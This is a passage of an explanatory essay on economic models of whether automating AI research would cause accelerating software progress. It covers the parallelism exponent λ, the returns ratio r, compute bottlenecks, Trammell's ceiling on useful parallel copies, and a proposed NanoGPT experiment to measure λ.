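The last estimate from *AI 2027* is for a somewhat different system, and the rest rely on a few people's opinions or on λ itself. For its simulations, Forethought chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is close to 7.7 by coincidence. It says it went below 15 out of caution and because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easy improvements already.

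### Whether progress keeps accelerating

Once copies do the research, better software lets the company run more copies, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those copies improve the software further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, argues that this feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold. If research speed grows with workforce size to the power 0.3, a workforce 100 times as large does research about four times as fast. This calculation doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

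In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software doubles the labour, which multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Each doubling also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Their median values imply a β of 0.25, so the pace is divided by about 1.19. Each doubling therefore takes about 3.4% less time than the one before.

The ratio r summarizes the balance. It is the exponent on labour divided by β, here 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Unlike λ, r can be estimated from history, because it equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

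The estimate is still very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of computer-vision software doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. They doubled this figure to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because the size of the hardware would stay fixed, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and their simulations use values from 0.4 to 3.6.

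How much λ matters here depends on whether β is held fixed. If β stays at 0.25 and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, r falls to 0.8 and progress slows with every doubling. The acceleration disappears once λ is below 0.5. But the evidence is about r, so anyone who changes λ should also adjust β to fit the same history. r then stays at 1.2, and progress accelerates at first whatever λ is.

Forethought takes the second approach, varying r separately from p, its name for the exponent on labour after the penalty (0.3 in the median case). The following figures use the model's median values for everything except p: software progress first jumps to eight times its recent pace of one doubling every three months, and the limit is about 44 doublings away.

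| Exponent on labour, p | Equivalent λ | Software doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 24 |

Changing p fourfold hardly changes the result. A milder penalty even makes progress over the year slightly slower, because keeping r fixed then requires a higher β, which slows progress more as the software approaches its limit. In the median case, the pace rises only about 16% above the level it reaches in its first jump, peaks after eight doublings and then declines.

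Twenty-six doublings in a year would be 6.5 years of software progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden count software as half of all AI progress, so this is about 3.25 years of overall progress. That fits their main results, which give a probability of about 60% for more than three years of progress within the first year and about 20% for more than ten. They warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

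λ therefore has little effect on what follows the jump in this model, but it can have a large effect on the jump itself. Doubling the initial speed makes everything afterwards happen twice as fast, and Forethought draws that speed from its own range, independently of λ. If the 900-fold labour were all ordinary copies and λ were 0.2, the first jump would be twofold instead of eightfold.

### When copies have to share the chips

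If research labour grows 900-fold while compute for experiments stays the same, each hour of labour has 1/900 as much compute. Forethought's formula uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption.

A slightly lower elasticity changes the result a lot. The next table shows the effect of multiplying labour by 900 when labour and compute count equally at the start, compute stays fixed and λ is 1.

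| Elasticity of substitution | Research pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, λ has almost no effect, because any large workforce soon reaches the limit. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in producing software. Thinking and experiments are a different pair of inputs, so this estimate doesn't establish the elasticity between them, but it shows that values well below 1 are plausible.

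The interviews for *AI 2027* suggest that compute matters less than Forethought assumes. AI researchers thought that with a tenth of the compute they would make progress 40% more slowly, whereas an exponent of 0.5 on compute implies a 68% slowdown. But researchers who lose nine tenths of their compute can drop their least useful experiments first, and it is hard to know how well that would work with only 1/900 of the compute.

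In a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, as Forethought describes it, AI companies have 30 times fewer researchers, each of whom thinks 30 times more slowly, and the reader judges how much slower progress would be. Anyone who thinks it would be much slower has reason to expect a large gain from automating research. Forethought's formula gives the same factor for this slowdown as for the speedup from automation, so the slow company would take 15 years to make a normal year's progress.

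The comparison is useful because people have better intuitions about a company short of researchers than about one with 900 times as many. But the argument assumes that adding researchers speeds up research by the same factor that removing them slows it down. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour 900-fold makes research about 450 times slower, while raising it 900-fold makes research only twice as fast.

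People limit research in the same way if AI can't do every task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that when AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people have to do the rest, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

even with unlimited compute. L is the amount of human labour and σ, which is below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the people could do without AI.

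| Share of tasks AI can do | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 460 | 10,000 |

When σ is close to 0, the ceiling is 1/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's limit with the human tasks as the serial fraction. When σ is higher, people can partly make up for the shortage by concentrating on the tasks that only they can do. In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a field also depends on the share of its research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Only more people, or AI that can do more of the tasks, would raise these ceilings, and progress in λ would not.

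### A ceiling on the number of useful copies

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, thinks the standard formula has a more basic fault. For any λ above zero, it implies that a large enough research force can make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ at 0.3, a trillion times as many copies would make research about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell's counterexample is a project to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

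He therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or agents divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include Anthropic's agent teams and an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the raw effort and the effort that parallelization technology can put to use.

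Suppose a laboratory's tools can coordinate at most 10,000 copies. With an exponent of 0.3, the standard formula predicts that each tenfold increase in copies doubles the pace of research. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 does double it, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds nothing until the tools improve.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. Training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Copies also need to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Running every possible experiment and keeping the best is not a feasible way to avoid these steps. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With current technology, storing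 them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

What happens after automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases.

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard forecast holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
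- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without making it rise indefinitely.

Combining this ceiling with Forethought's median values shows how much the ceiling affects the outcome. Suppose copies have reached the ceiling, and each doubling of software raises the number of copies that can work usefully by some factor.

| Growth in useful copies per doubling of software | Change in the time the next doubling takes |
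|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4% less |
| 1.9 times | 2% less |
| 1.78 times | None |
| 1.5 times | 5% more |
| None | 19% more |

Progress accelerates only if the number of useful copies grows by a factor of at least 2^(1/r) with each doubling of software. This threshold is high, at 78% growth, mainly because Forethought's median r is only slightly above 1. If r were 3, 26% growth would be enough. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling on useful copies rises.

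Trammell thinks that a shortage of research effort has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to divide that effort. If so, historical estimates of r come from a period when the ceiling didn't matter, and even a perfect estimate wouldn't show what happens above it. If r is below 1, however, his model and the standard one both imply that progress won't explode without growing inputs, whatever λ and the ceiling are.

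### Abler copies and richer companies

The objection applies most strongly to literal copies. In Forethought's model, "doubling software" can mean making the AI more capable or faster, and the model converts such a gain into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. Davidson accepts that it would be very unrealistic to assume literal copies keep helping without limit, but he thinks most of the growth in the model's "copies" would come from greater capability.

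Davidson's argument roughly supposes that a slightly better researcher is worth three ordinary ones, and that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further step in ability also makes progress 1.5 times as fast, ten steps make it about 58 times as fast. The model counts this as 3^10, or about 59,000, ordinary researchers, though in reality even that many might not match one researcher of that ability. Both the conversion to copies and the absence of a ceiling are unrealistic, but Davidson hopes that the two errors roughly cancel.

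That defence relies on another uncertain assumption, that each step in ability keeps helping as much as the last. It also means that a forecast of very fast progress from this model doesn't predict the effect of adding copies alone. If ability stopped improving and only the number of copies grew, Davidson's argument would no longer work against Trammell's.

Trammell agrees that ability could rise without any gain in parallelization, and lists other ways around the ceiling. Copies presumably won't leave a leading laboratory to start a competitor, which some growth models treat as a large benefit to research. Copies now differ from one another much less than people do, but developers may eventually make them think more differently than people do. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

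He also concedes that copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical weights and contexts and exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Replacing human researchers with copies could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal in one step, though a workforce that keeps growing would still eventually reach the higher ceiling. The experiments on cooperation are a reason to be cautious about the size of that step.

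Feedback can also come through money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, models one loop in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and another in which higher output pays for more research. Forethought's simulations hold the supply of chips for experiments constant, but extra revenue could buy more. The simulations are conservative in that respect, and a company that can keep buying chips is less likely to run into the limits in the elasticity table.

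These models matter to people who forecast AI risk. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists, including Trammell, to study simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. METR (2026) wants to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow faster than they have in the past five years. Neither λ nor the ceiling can be estimated from those years, because people did most of the research then.

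### An experiment that could measure λ

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. His three cases depend on how far investment can raise that size, which could be measured by repeating the experiment with better coordination tools.

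The experiment has to separate the loss from parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. A larger group reaches the harder improvements sooner, so its output per agent would fall even if the agents coordinated perfectly. One solution is to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same point. If a hundred agents achieve in one day what ten agents achieve in four, ten times the agents worked four times as fast, and λ is about 0.6. If the ten agents take two days, λ is about 0.3.

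The researchers would also have to decide how to supply compute. If the hundred agents get ten times as many chips for experiments as the ten agents, the comparison measures λ. If both groups get the same number of chips, it measures the smaller exponent that Forethought calls p, which combines λ with the shortage of compute. Running both versions would show how much of the loss comes from λ and how much from the shortage of compute. A laboratory that can't get more chips would care mostly about p.

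Trammell has also suggested studying the improvements already made to NanoGPT's training. If most of them work without the others, a large group could have found them at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers would probably have had to find them in order, and no number of agents would have sped this up much. This study would be cheaper because the improvements are already recorded, but it could only show what a perfectly coordinated group might have done.

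A λ measured on NanoGPT would probably be too high for research on the largest models. NanoGPT's training runs are short and cheap, so an agent can try an idea, see the result and try another many times a day. An experiment on a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for much longer, so agents would have fewer chances to learn from each other in the same time. The measurement would still be better evidence than the guess of 0.6 that Forethought has to use now.
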